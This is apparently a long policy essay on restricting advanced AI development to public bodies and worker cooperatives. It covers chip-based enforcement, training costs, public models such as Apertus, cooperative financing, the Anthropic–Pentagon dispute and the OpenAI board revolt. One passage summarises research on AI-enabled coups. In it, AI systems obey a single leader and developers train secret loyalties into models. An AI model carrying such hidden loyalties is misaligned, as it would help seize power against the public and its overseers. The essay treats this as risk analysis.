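Critics of licensing argue that AI is basically mathematics and software, which spread too easily for governments to control. The chips have many lawful uses, the models fit on a hard drive, and training keeps getting cheaper. A law strict enough to catch everyone would have to police every computer, as Howard feared. A milder law would burden honest developers without stopping the others.

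The usual reply is that a new frontier model still requires an enormous number of chips. Belfield counts one to three suppliers at many steps of the chip supply chain, so officials could begin with a few companies instead of millions of programmers. These companies know who buys their products, and their customers run large buildings that use a lot of electricity. The remote-access rule relies on the same idea, but it is too new for anyone to know how well its checks on customers work.

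The two sides are partly talking about different models. The reply is convincing for the largest new training runs but much less so for models that were at the frontier two years ago. In the example above, a run of 10²⁶ operations took 25,000 chips for 116 days. If efficiency improves sixfold every year, training a model with the same ability roughly two years later would take only about 760 chips for the same period. A customer could then rent that many chips without exceeding the limit in the American remote-access rule.

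A restriction enforced through chips would therefore give public bodies and cooperatives a temporary lead with each new generation of models. A two-year lead might be long enough to fix software flaws or prepare defences against a dangerous ability before private companies had it. The restriction would not permanently keep that ability out of private hands, and a government that tried to would have to monitor smaller and smaller users.

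### State enforcement and private lawsuits

The state would enforce an ownership law, but a cooperative that used a copyfarleft licence to stop companies from using its model would have to enforce the licence itself.

| | State enforcement | Lawsuit by a licence holder |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects a breach | Chip suppliers, cloud companies and inspectors | The developer, who has to recognise its model inside someone else's product |
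| Who pays | Taxpayers, and the companies that have to keep records | The developer, at least until it wins |
| Who is bound | Everyone the country's law can reach, including companies that train their own models | People who use that particular model, and perhaps only those who accepted the terms |

The state's main advantage is that it can check for breaches without suspecting anyone in particular. It can require a cloud company to keep records of every large customer, and it can send inspectors. A cooperative that licenses out its model normally needs some evidence of a breach before it can sue and ask a court to order the other side to disclose its files. It might never get that evidence if a company used the model only on its own servers.

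## Could public bodies and cooperatives build advanced AI?

If officials enforced the restriction, only public bodies and worker cooperatives could legally develop advanced AI. Private companies now have most of the money, chips and skilled staff. A rich government could probably afford to replace these companies, but only by spending far more on AI than governments do today. A worker cooperative could not raise that much money without a government's help.

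### What frontier development costs

Anthropic published detailed accounts in the autumn of 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts its operating expenses at $17.5 billion for the three months to September, slightly more than its revenue. According to the research firm Sacra, $9.9 billion of this went on compute and infrastructure, or about $107 million a day. The compute and infrastructure figure covers serving customers as well as training. It is higher than the $8.945 billion total for the previous six months, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure.

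Public AI budgets are much smaller than those of leading AI companies. South Korea's government, one of the most ambitious, budgeted 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI in 2026, enough to cover Anthropic's expenses for about five weeks. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, but the plan relies partly on private investors.

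Some governments could afford much more. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $70 billion a year, which is about 1% of US federal spending but well over half of Switzerland's federal budget.

A single training run costs less than these totals suggest. GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 650 million chip-hours if each chip does 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists a model called Olmo 3.1 that cost about $2 per chip-hour to train. At that price, the Astra run would cost $1.3 billion. The paper also cites an estimate that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run, which would put the cost of developing Astra between $1.6 billion and $5.2 billion.

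Many governments could pay that once. However, a buyer in a hurry would probably pay more than $2 an hour, and Anthropic says that compute costs it significantly more under short-term contracts than under long-term ones. The government would also need a new model every year or so to keep up.

### What public projects have produced

Switzerland has the best-documented public model, Apertus. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the centre's Alps machine has 10,752 advanced Nvidia chips. The largest version of the model has 70 billion weights, and its first training run, which finished in 2025, took about six million chip-hours. For version 1.5, released in October 2026, the team added images, sound and better reasoning, using about two million more. At $2 per chip-hour,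 the two rounds would cost about $16 million, an amount Anthropic spent on compute in under four hours. The estimate excludes salaries, experiments and failed runs.

Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of training data. With 70 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens, Apertus needed about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 1% of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. That is also below the threshold of 10²⁵ in both of Senator Sanders's bills, so Apertus would not count as advanced AI under either. Training a model on Astra's scale would take Alps almost seven years, even if it did nothing else.

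Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, compared it with other open-weight models. None of the models could reason at length before answering.

| Test (% correct) | Apertus 1.5, 70 billion weights | EuroLLM, 22 billion | Olmo 3.1, 32 billion | K2-V2, 70 billion | Google's Gemma 4, 31 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 56.4 | 49.1 | 66.0 | 73.3 | 84.8 |
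| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 64.0 | 43.2 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 96.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 70.3 | 51.6 | 86.9 | 74.5 | 92.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 32.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 54.2 | 72.1 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 69.8 | 66.3 | 61.4 | 71.2 | 77.8 |

Google's Gemma 4 is less than half the size of Apertus and beats it on every test in the table, including the one about Switzerland. Gemma 4 is not Google's best model, so Apertus is further behind the best models than the table shows. Sanders and Schneier, who want more public models, accept that Apertus trails the leading models but rate it far higher for openness and respect for copyright.

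Few of the other models in the table come from organisations that would qualify. A non-profit institute in Seattle made Olmo. K2-V2 has the best overall scores after Gemma, but it comes from a university in Abu Dhabi, whose government would fail a test of free elections. European universities built EuroLLM with a private company as a partner.

Apertus has a clear advantage in Romansh, which commercial developers have little reason to support because it has only tens of thousands of speakers. Bilingual judges rated translations from German into one variety of Romansh without knowing which model had produced them. The smaller Apertus model scored 77%, against 3.5% for EuroLLM and zero for a model from the French company Mistral.

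Money explains only part of the gap in general ability. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training of its V3 model, less than half of what the first Apertus took, yet V3 was much stronger and came out nine months earlier. The Swiss team deliberately accepted some handicaps by using only openly available data, leaving out websites that had opted out, and covering more than 1,000 languages. But DeepSeek also had better engineering. Lu and colleagues, who include builders of Apertus and of Singapore's SEA-LION models, write that good training software can double efficiency, that nobody sells such software for the largest runs, and that very few people can write it.

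The Swiss engineers reported that a small error led them to drop a final stage of training from their 70-billion-weight model. The stage seemed to make the model worse at mathematics, but after the release they found that the cause was a mismatch in how two stages split text into tokens.

Other national projects are smaller or less independent:

- The Dutch government gave €13.5 million to GPT-NL. TNO's *GPT‑NL* names its builders as TNO, a research organisation, with the computing cooperative SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026) describes the aim as finding out how to develop generative AI within privacy and copyright law. GPT-NL is not among the large models that Xu and colleagues tested.
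- Germany put about €20 million into Soofi. Its latest model, which Rik Sanders (2026), in *Kort*, reported in July, has 30 billion weights and uses about three billion at a time.
- Singapore's team adapted Meta's Llama to Southeast Asian languages instead of starting from nothing. Its 70-billion-weight version took about 76,000 chip-hours, little more than 1% of the first Apertus run. The team later went back to a smaller model because users wanted something cheaper to run.

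Singapore's approach is very good value, but it depends on private companies releasing strong models. If every country adopted the restriction, Meta could not train another Llama for public bodies to adapt. Apertus also depends partly on private companies, because its developers used an Alibaba model to judge whether the smaller version's answers followed their charter of values. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) calls technical support from Nvidia and the computer maker HPE "instrumental", though a restriction on developers would not stop suppliers from helping.

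These projects show that public bodies can train useful models for modest sums. They are weak evidence about what a government could do with $50 billion, because no democratic government has tried.

### Why cooperatives find capital hard to raise

Private laboratories grew by selling shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total Anthropic had raised at $141 billion. In a worker cooperative the workers hold the votes, so an investor who puts in $1 billion has no say over the board and may fear that the members will raise their own wages and leave no profit. Banks will lend against buildings or steady income, but a new laboratory has little of either.

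Members of a worker cooperative have limited savings and good reason not to risk them in the cooperative, because if it fails they lose their jobs and their savings together. They also face what economists call a "horizon problem". A member who will retire in three years, for example, has a reason to vote for higher pay now rather than for a data centre that will take ten years to pay off. In most cooperatives she gets back only the money in her own account when she retires, whereas in an ordinary company she could sell her shares at a price that reflected the later profits.

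Existing cooperatives could not easily fill the gap. Mondragon's sales are about €11 billion a year, less than Anthropic's expenses in a single quarter. Cooperative banks are far larger. France's Crédit Agricole has more than €2 trillion in assets, but these are mostly loans already made with depositors' money. European rules also generally stop a bank from lending more than a quarter of its core capital to one client. A bank with €40 billion in core capital could therefore lend a laboratory at most €10 billion, and lending that much would be reckless. Stanford Social Innovation Review notes that the International Cooperative Alliance represents about a billion members, but that its structure suits advocacy better than running shared computing.

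Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, conclude that no community-based process can realistically overcome the barriers of capital and scale to training the largest models. They want communities to help adapt finished models instead. That would suit a cooperative of nurses or translators, but whoever can pay for training would still decide what to train.

### A cooperative that needs $10 billion

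To raise $10 billion, a cooperative laboratory with 3,000 members would need $3.3 million from each. That total equals nearly five months of Anthropic's compute spending at the average rate for the first nine months of 2026. Contributions of $50,000 per member would raise only $150 million. Saving the $10 billion from profits would take more than 30 years, even if the cooperative set aside $100,000 per member every year.

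| Source of the missing $9.85 billion | What it would require | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | Investors who accept no control | Members could pay themselves first |
| Public loan at 4% over five years | Repayments of $2.2 billion a year | The lender may demand control |
| Federation of cooperatives | 985,000 people contributing $10,000 each | Contributors will want a say |
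| Conversion of an existing company | Buying out or replacing its owners | The price |

Selling non-voting shares is a plausible way to raise capital. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers the public about 800 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion. The buyers will get very little control because the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses most of the directors, and a single share with no right to profits gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Business partners already hold shares with almost no votes.

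A cooperative could copy this by giving each worker one vote, giving no votes to anyone else, and selling the rights to profit separately. Investors trust Anthropic's founders partly because they also own ordinary shares and gain when the price rises. A cooperative would have to reassure investors in another way, such as limiting members' pay until investors had received an agreed dividend. If investors could block changes to that limit, they would have some control, and the law would need to allow this without letting them run the laboratory.

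A public loan leaves the votes with the workers, and has a precedent in the American electricity cooperatives. Under a 1936 law, the government lent them money to build power lines and gave them up to 25 years to repay. Over 25 years, a $9.85 billion loan at 4% would cost about $630 million a year. But AI chips may be worth little after five years, and repaying the loan in that time would cost $2.2 billion a year, or nearly $740,000 per member. The laboratory would need a very profitable model almost immediately. If it fell behind on payments, the government would have to write off the loan or take over the laboratory, and either would weaken the laboratory's independence.

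A federation would spread the risk, but a million contributors is a large number to recruit. Even if everyone who works for Mondragon contributed equally, each would have to put in about $138,000. The contributors could lend the money without becoming members. If they joined instead, they would outvote the laboratory's 3,000 workers, and because most members would not work there, the laboratory would not meet the usual definition of a worker cooperative.

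Converting an existing company avoids building everything from scratch, but somebody has to pay the current owners. In an ordinary employee buy-out, a trust borrows the purchase price and the company repays the loan out of profits. That works when the price is modest and the company's income is steady. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. At a price of around $1 trillion, the interest alone at 4% would be $40 billion a year.

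Of these sources, non-voting shares and public loans could plausibly raise the first $10 billion if the state accepted much of the risk, but they would be much less likely to raise another $10 billion every few months.

### How well cooperatives perform

Cooperatives do well in most studies that compare them with ordinary companies. In *Participation and Productivity* (1995), Craig and Pencavel compared plywood mills in Washington State between 1968 and 1986. After allowing for the labour, wood and machinery each mill used, they estimated that the cooperatives produced 6% to 14% more than the main group of conventional mills.

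Fakhfakh, Pérotin and Gago (2012) studied about 7,000 French companies, including some 500 worker cooperatives. They estimated how much output each type of company got from its workers and equipment, industry by industry. The cooperatives were at least as productive as the ordinary companies, which in several industries would have produced more by working as the cooperatives did. The cooperatives also showed little sign of being short of capital.

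Cooperatives also seem to last. Burdín (2014) used social security records to follow Uruguayan companies from 1997 to 2009. After he allowed for differences such as size and industry, worker-run companies were 29% less likely than others to close in any given period. One likely reason is that members accept lower pay in a bad year to keep their jobs. Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi (2006) found in Italian records from 1982 to 1994 that wages in cooperatives were about 14% lower on average than in other companies and changed more, but employment was steadier.

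These studies are good evidence that workers can run a business competently. They cannot fully separate the effect of cooperative ownership from the effects of who chooses it and in which industries. The data also leave out cooperatives that never raised enough money to start, which matters a great deal for AI.

The plywood result is the hardest to apply to an AI laboratory. A mill used established machinery to make a standard product, and many members did similar jobs and could see who was slacking. An AI laboratory depends on specialists whose work their colleagues may struggle to judge, and it must keep replacing very expensive equipment. Service companies also rely on skill, but most need little capital. Even if the highest estimate, a 14% gain in productivity, applied to AI, a cooperative with $150 million would do the work of an ordinary company with $171 million, which is still far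 short of $10 billion.

Survival is also an imperfect measure of whether cooperatives could build advanced AI. A cooperative might last for decades by adapting other people's models, as many software companies do, without training an advanced one itself.

### Taking over an existing laboratory

A government that took over a laboratory would immediately get its models, code, customers and data centre contracts, so it would not have to catch up. It would also take on the laboratory's spending commitments. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, but its spending commitments were six times that. A government that wanted to slow development might have to pay for compute it no longer needed, or pay to end the contracts.

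A government that nationalised an AI laboratory could not acquire its staff. California, where several leading laboratories are based, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Lu and colleagues warn that losing one lead architect can delay a frontier model by months or years. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board took him back within days. Employees of a nationalised laboratory could put the same pressure on a minister.

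If most of the laboratory's staff left, its finished models would still work. Engineers from elsewhere could probably keep the service running, which might satisfy a government that mainly wanted to control existing models. Training a better model would be much harder, because much of the necessary knowledge is in people's heads. The laboratory's lead would then shrink as developers abroad found cheaper methods.

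A national ban on private AI development would leave American researchers with fewer employers to choose from, but they could still move to a foreign company or a different industry. High salaries would persuade some to stay. Paying 1,000 researchers $2 million each would cost $2 billion a year, about a fifth of what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter. The obstacle is political, since most American civil servants earn less than $200,000. Private contractors run most American national laboratories and can pay more. A government could use the same arrangement, but a private company would then remain in charge of the staff.

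Conversion to a cooperative might keep more people, because it would give them a vote and perhaps a share of the profits, but it could lose some of the most valuable ones. In a later study of Uruguayan companies, *Equality Under Threat by the Talented* (2016), Burdín found that high-ability members of worker-run companies were more likely than other members to leave, which is consistent with the flatter pay in such companies. If the other members agreed, an AI cooperative could pay its top researchers more while still giving every member one vote.

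The way the government acquired the company would also affect whether employees stayed. Many own shares, so seizure without compensation would take savings from people the new owner needed to keep. A purchase at market value would avoid that grievance but make some of them rich enough to retire.

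## Would governments or workers use control better?

The restriction rests on the assumption that owners who answer to voters or workers make safer and fairer decisions than owners who answer to investors. If they don't, a country would spend a great deal to change who runs its laboratories and get much the same decisions. Accountability also protects only the people an owner answers to, and advanced AI could harm many others.

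Suppose a laboratory can earn $3 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the world would be better off without the release. If the damage fell equally on all eight billion people, each person's expected loss would be $1.25.

| Who owns the laboratory and shares the profit | Gain per owner | Expected loss per owner | Decision if owners are selfish |
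|---|---|---|---|
| One founder | $3 billion | $1.25 | Release |
| 3,000 workers | $1 million | $1.25 | Release |
| 340 million Americans | $8.82 | $1.25 | Release |
| Eight billion people | $0.38 | $1.25 | Don't release |

If a cooperative or a national government replaced the founder, it would receive the money instead but would still release the model. Real voters are less selfish than this assumes, and even selfish Americans would refuse if more than 30% of the damage fell on them. A court could also change the decision without changing the owner, by making the laboratory pay for all the harm it caused. But a company worth $100 billion can't pay $1 trillion. It could lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss would be $1 billion and it would still release the model.

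### A government that needs its citizens less

A single state project could weaken the checks on the state. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that powerful institutions invest in people largely because they need them. Workers pay taxes, soldiers fight and officials carry out orders, so a ruler who mistreats them risks strikes, mutinies and an empty treasury. If the state owned AI that did most of this work, it would depend much less on its citizens. They might still have the right to vote, but they would have little power to resist a leader who cancelled an election.

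*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone who seizes power today needs help from many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI systems trained to obey one leader would not refuse. A developer could also train a secret loyalty into a system that a government later bought.

Oil offers a partial test, because a government funded by oil needs less from its taxpayers. Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries for much longer and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their oil income rose. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. Existing institutions can therefore survive a government's financial independence, but AI could put much more strain on them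 because, unlike oil, it could also replace soldiers and civil servants.

The Intelligence Curse expressed hope for several years in which people and AI would still need each other. If the trend at the time had continued, AI would have been almost seven years away from reliably completing software tasks that take a person a month. The trend has since sped up, and METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Citizens may have less time to secure their position than The Intelligence Curse assumed.

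This argument is strongest against a single national project. If the rule allowed several countries, state governments and independent cooperatives to have advanced AI, no one group would control all of it, although a national government could still try to take over the others.

### If a company won instead

Supporters of a government project reply that a company with the same power would be even less accountable. Citizens have some experience of removing governments, but none of removing the shareholders of a company more powerful than the state. Forethought describes democracy as the best approach to political power that anyone has tried. This argument is a good reason to prefer an elected government if one organisation is certain to win, but a weaker reason to create a single winner where there are now several competitors.

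A government project would also face some outside checks. Forethought suggests that other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips unless the leading country shared its model weights. This pressure would be less effective against a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain and had fewer rivals outside it. So although sharing a project among several democracies makes it harder for one member to seize control, it also makes it harder for outsiders to restrain the group.

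The coalition's voting rules would matter too. If each country had one vote, the people of about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power as an American. If votes followed population, a government could gain power by creating "digital citizens" or by using artificial wombs to raise its birth rate. Forethought would fix each country's share in advance, but accepts that fixed shares could become very unfair. If two countries began with 50 million people and equal votes, and one grew to 500 million, each of its citizens would have a tenth of the influence of a citizen in the other.

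*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes limits that could apply to either a company or a government. Developers would train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, outside auditors would check them for hidden loyalties, and several institutions would have access to the most capable systems so that no small group had exclusive access. *The Intelligence Curse* recommends avoiding centralisation of AI altogether. It proposes that governments fund defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing wastewater for new diseases, because a catastrophe would probably lead the public to accept a state takeover. These defences would be useful regardless of who owned the AI laboratories, but they would have to be in place before dangerous models appeared.

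### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government's conflict with Anthropic gave some evidence of how elected officials behave when they want more control over AI. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies started using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, and the company's terms for the military always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly what the military did with the model.

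In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance but dropped most of the others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that lawmakers had not anticipated AI when they wrote existing surveillance law. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

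On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. The day after the designation became final, the official who had written the justification emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

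Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it and denied it a fair hearing. The government had justified its actions in a single four-page memorandum and had since abandoned the memorandum's main claim, that Anthropic could secretly access its model after delivery. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

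Four weeks later, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the designation under the other law. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought Hegseth could reasonably worry that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation, and it rejected the retaliation claim. One judge in the majority had called the technology a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

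Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's argument that companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop that a bipartisan group of former officials supported the request, which was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

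The military began moving its classified work from Anthropic to other systems without waiting for the courts. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was about to finish the move.

### What the dispute shows about elected control

The Pentagon had a serious argument, since the president was chosen by voters and Amodei by nobody outside Anthropic. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier the military relies on should not keep control over lawful uses of its technology. Anthropic agreed that private companies should have no role in operational decisions, but it regarded its two exceptions as limits on broad types of use.

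However, the elected government wanted fewer safeguards than the private company did. "All lawful uses" also leaves the decision to laws that Congress may have written before the technology existed. Congress could ban or allow each use itself, which would give voters much more say than a contract or an order from the defence secretary does. Officials also disagreed among themselves. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the ban in September after comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

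If the Pentagon had owned the laboratory, there would have been no contract to dispute and no company to file a lawsuit. An engineer who objected could have resigned, but might have broken secrecy law by explaining why. Private ownership gave the objectors legal representation and a public platform. An independent cooperative could also have refused and sued, so the dispute is evidence for keeping developers separate from the government rather than for having shareholders.

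Competition limited the power of both Anthropic and the government. Anthropic's refusal could not deprive the military of AI because Hegseth had other suppliers, which also made the refusal a weaker safeguard. The government's ban could not put Anthropic out of business because the company had other customers, although it expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue. A state monopoly would remove the rival suppliers, and a private monopoly would make the military dependent on one company's opinions.

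The courts mattered as much as the owners. Two courts considered similar complaints about retaliation and reached opposite conclusions. The court that ruled for the Pentagon had refused in April to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, that court contrasted financial harm to a single company with the risk of judges managing military procurement during a war. Its deference is a reason to doubt that courts would restrain a national AI project, which the government would probably describe as a matter of national security.

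This is also only one dispute with one administration. A different government might have demanded stricter limits than the company's. But a restriction by type of owner would have to work under any elected government, including one that the restriction's supporters disliked.

### The OpenAI revolt

The best evidence of what AI workers do with power comes from OpenAI in November 2023. A non-profit board controlled the company and had a duty to put humanity's interests before investors' profits. Its three outside directors owned no stake in the company. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it thought he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave staff few details.

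About 740 employees, or 96% of the staff, eventually signed the letter threatening to leave for Microsoft and demanding that the directors resign. Signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman. When Altman returned after five days, all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake. Investors were about to buy some of their holdings at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, about three times its value earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

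Money may not have decided the matter, since many employees admired Altman and the board had barely explained itself. Microsoft had also offered to match their pay. A law firm's review for the new board concluded in March 2024 that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Helen Toner, one of the dismissed directors, later said that he had repeatedly withheld information from the board. The staff couldn't weigh these claims at the time because most of them had not heard the evidence. They also signed an open letter that colleagues could read, whereas a cooperative could hold a secret ballot after both sides had made their case.

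Still, workers with a large financial interest had united behind the company's leader and defeated directors whose job was to look after everyone else. A cooperative would have given those workers the legal right to do the same. That might be better than letting investors decide, but it would give the public no extra protection. Paying staff a fixed salary and giving part of the profit to a public fund would reduce the conflict of interest, though it would make recruitment harder.

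Equity also affected what people said. In May 2024 journalists discovered that OpenAI had threatened, in its departure papers, to take back shares that former employees had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then abandoned the practice. The following month, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. California's SB 53 now protects some AI workers who report catastrophic dangers. This helps outsiders learn what a laboratory is doing without giving its workers shares or votes.

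### Unions and staff letters

Workers have sometimes restrained AI companies without owning them. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it withdrew that promise in February 2025.

Two months later, the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of the company's military connections. That was well short of a majority of DeepMind's roughly 2,000 employees in Britain. Even a recognised union would have limited power over military contracts, because when British law forces an employer to recognise a union, it normally requires bargaining only about pay, hours and holidays. A union would need the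 employer's agreement to get a say over weapons or model releases.

Data workers have organised too. In May 2023 more than 150 people in Nairobi voted to form a union of content moderators. They had worked for contractors that served companies including Meta, TikTok and OpenAI. Their complaints were mainly about pay and the psychological harm of the work, which shows that AI workers don't all want power for the same purposes. A cooperative that gave votes to moderators and other AI workers would have to choose between spending money on counselling for moderators and on chips.

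During the dispute with the Pentagon, employees of OpenAI and Google published an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, according to Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* (2026). OpenAI still reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Some employees of the two companies also submitted a brief to the appeals court in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The companies were free to ignore their employees, and might have acted differently if employees had been able to vote on military contracts.

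In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest of the recent letters, staff at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta warned that AI could soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools "to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Stan (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the organisers counted 1,171 after later additions.

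This is better evidence of concern for outsiders than the OpenAI revolt, because many signatories could lose money if development slowed. It is weaker evidence of how workers would vote, because the signatories are a small minority of the companies' staff and signing was a small sacrifice compared with halting a profitable project. Several signatories also hold senior positions. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, and WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026) mentions vice-presidents at Meta and Google.

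The signatories blame the race between companies and between countries. If they are right, turning every laboratory into a cooperative would not solve the main problem, because each cooperative would still fear falling behind the others. An agreement that bound all developers would address the race, whoever owned them.

### Accidents and pollution by type of owner

Larger comparisons of different owners come from older industries. Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared public and private facilities that had to obey the same American environmental laws: more than 3,000 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,200 water utilities. Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to break clean air rules, and public water utilities had 14% more health violations. Regulators were also about 20% less likely to fine public power plants and hospitals that broke the air rules.

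The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of ownership from differences in the facilities' age, budget and customers, but it shows a problem with relying on voters. A mayor who repairs an old water plant may have to raise bills, and residents notice a higher bill more easily than a missed test. The regulator may also hesitate to fine another part of government, because taxpayers would pay the fine.

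Privatisation provides another kind of test because the same industry changes owners. Evans (2007) compared British railway accidents after privatisation in the 1990s with the earlier trend under state ownership. Despite several notorious crashes, he found no evidence that privatisation had made the railways less safe overall. Hausman (2014) studied American nuclear reactors, about half of which had passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold power on the open market. She compared how safety changed at reactors after they were sold with how it changed at those that were not, and found that the sales had, if anything, improved safety. A reactor earns nothing while shut down, so its owner has a financial reason to avoid faults. Both industries also had strong safety regulators throughout.

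Profit works much less well where customers can't judge the quality of what they buy. Comondore and colleagues (2009) reviewed 82 studies of nursing homes. In 40 of them, every statistically significant result favoured non-profit homes, while in only three, every such result favoured for-profit homes. In research first published in 2021, Gupta, Howell and colleagues estimated that going to an American nursing home bought by a private equity firm raised a short-stay patient's chance of dying within 90 days by about a tenth. They used the distance from patients' houses to different homes to account for sicker patients possibly choosing particular owners.

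Buyers can't easily see whether an advanced AI model is safe, which seems to make it more like a nursing home than a reactor. This is the best support in these studies for keeping profit-seeking investors out of AI. But the comparison favours non-profit organisations, which a rule reserving AI for governments and worker cooperatives would exclude.

There is much less evidence about worker-owned companies. They have a good record on productivity and survival, but that does not show whether they protect outsiders, and few researchers have directly compared their pollution or accidents with those of similar private companies. There is more evidence about workers who have a say in a business without owning it. Morantz (2013) studied American underground coal mines from 1993 to 2010 and estimated that unionised mines had about a seventh to a third fewer serious injuries than non-union mines, and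 at least a quarter fewer deaths. Unionised mines reported more minor injuries, probably because their workers were more willing to report them. Robert Scholz and Sigurt Vitols (2019) found that large German companies were more likely to set targets for cutting emissions if workers had more influence on the board, though such companies may also differ in other ways.

The mining result is unsurprising, because miners are the people who die in mining accidents. Workers at Mondragon's car-parts cooperative got rid of fumes in their own workplace for the same reason: they were the ones exposed. Employees of an AI laboratory would share the risk of a global catastrophe with everyone else, but they would have no such personal stake in preventing biased hiring software or job losses in another country.

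### When the owner is also the regulator

America's nuclear weapons programme shows how secrecy can stop the public from controlling what its government owns. In December 1949, staff at the Atomic Energy Commission's Hanford plant in Washington State deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air as part of a military experiment in detecting Soviet nuclear plants. The iodine drifted over nearby towns. Residents did not find out until 1986, when the government made thousands of pages of documents public, so they could not hold politicians accountable for the release in the intervening elections.

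Legal immunity protected the federal government from some pollution fines that a private owner could have faced. Ohio sued the government over waste from a uranium plant, and in 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the state could not collect fines for past violations because Congress had not clearly given up that immunity. Congress changed the hazardous-waste law later that year to allow such fines.

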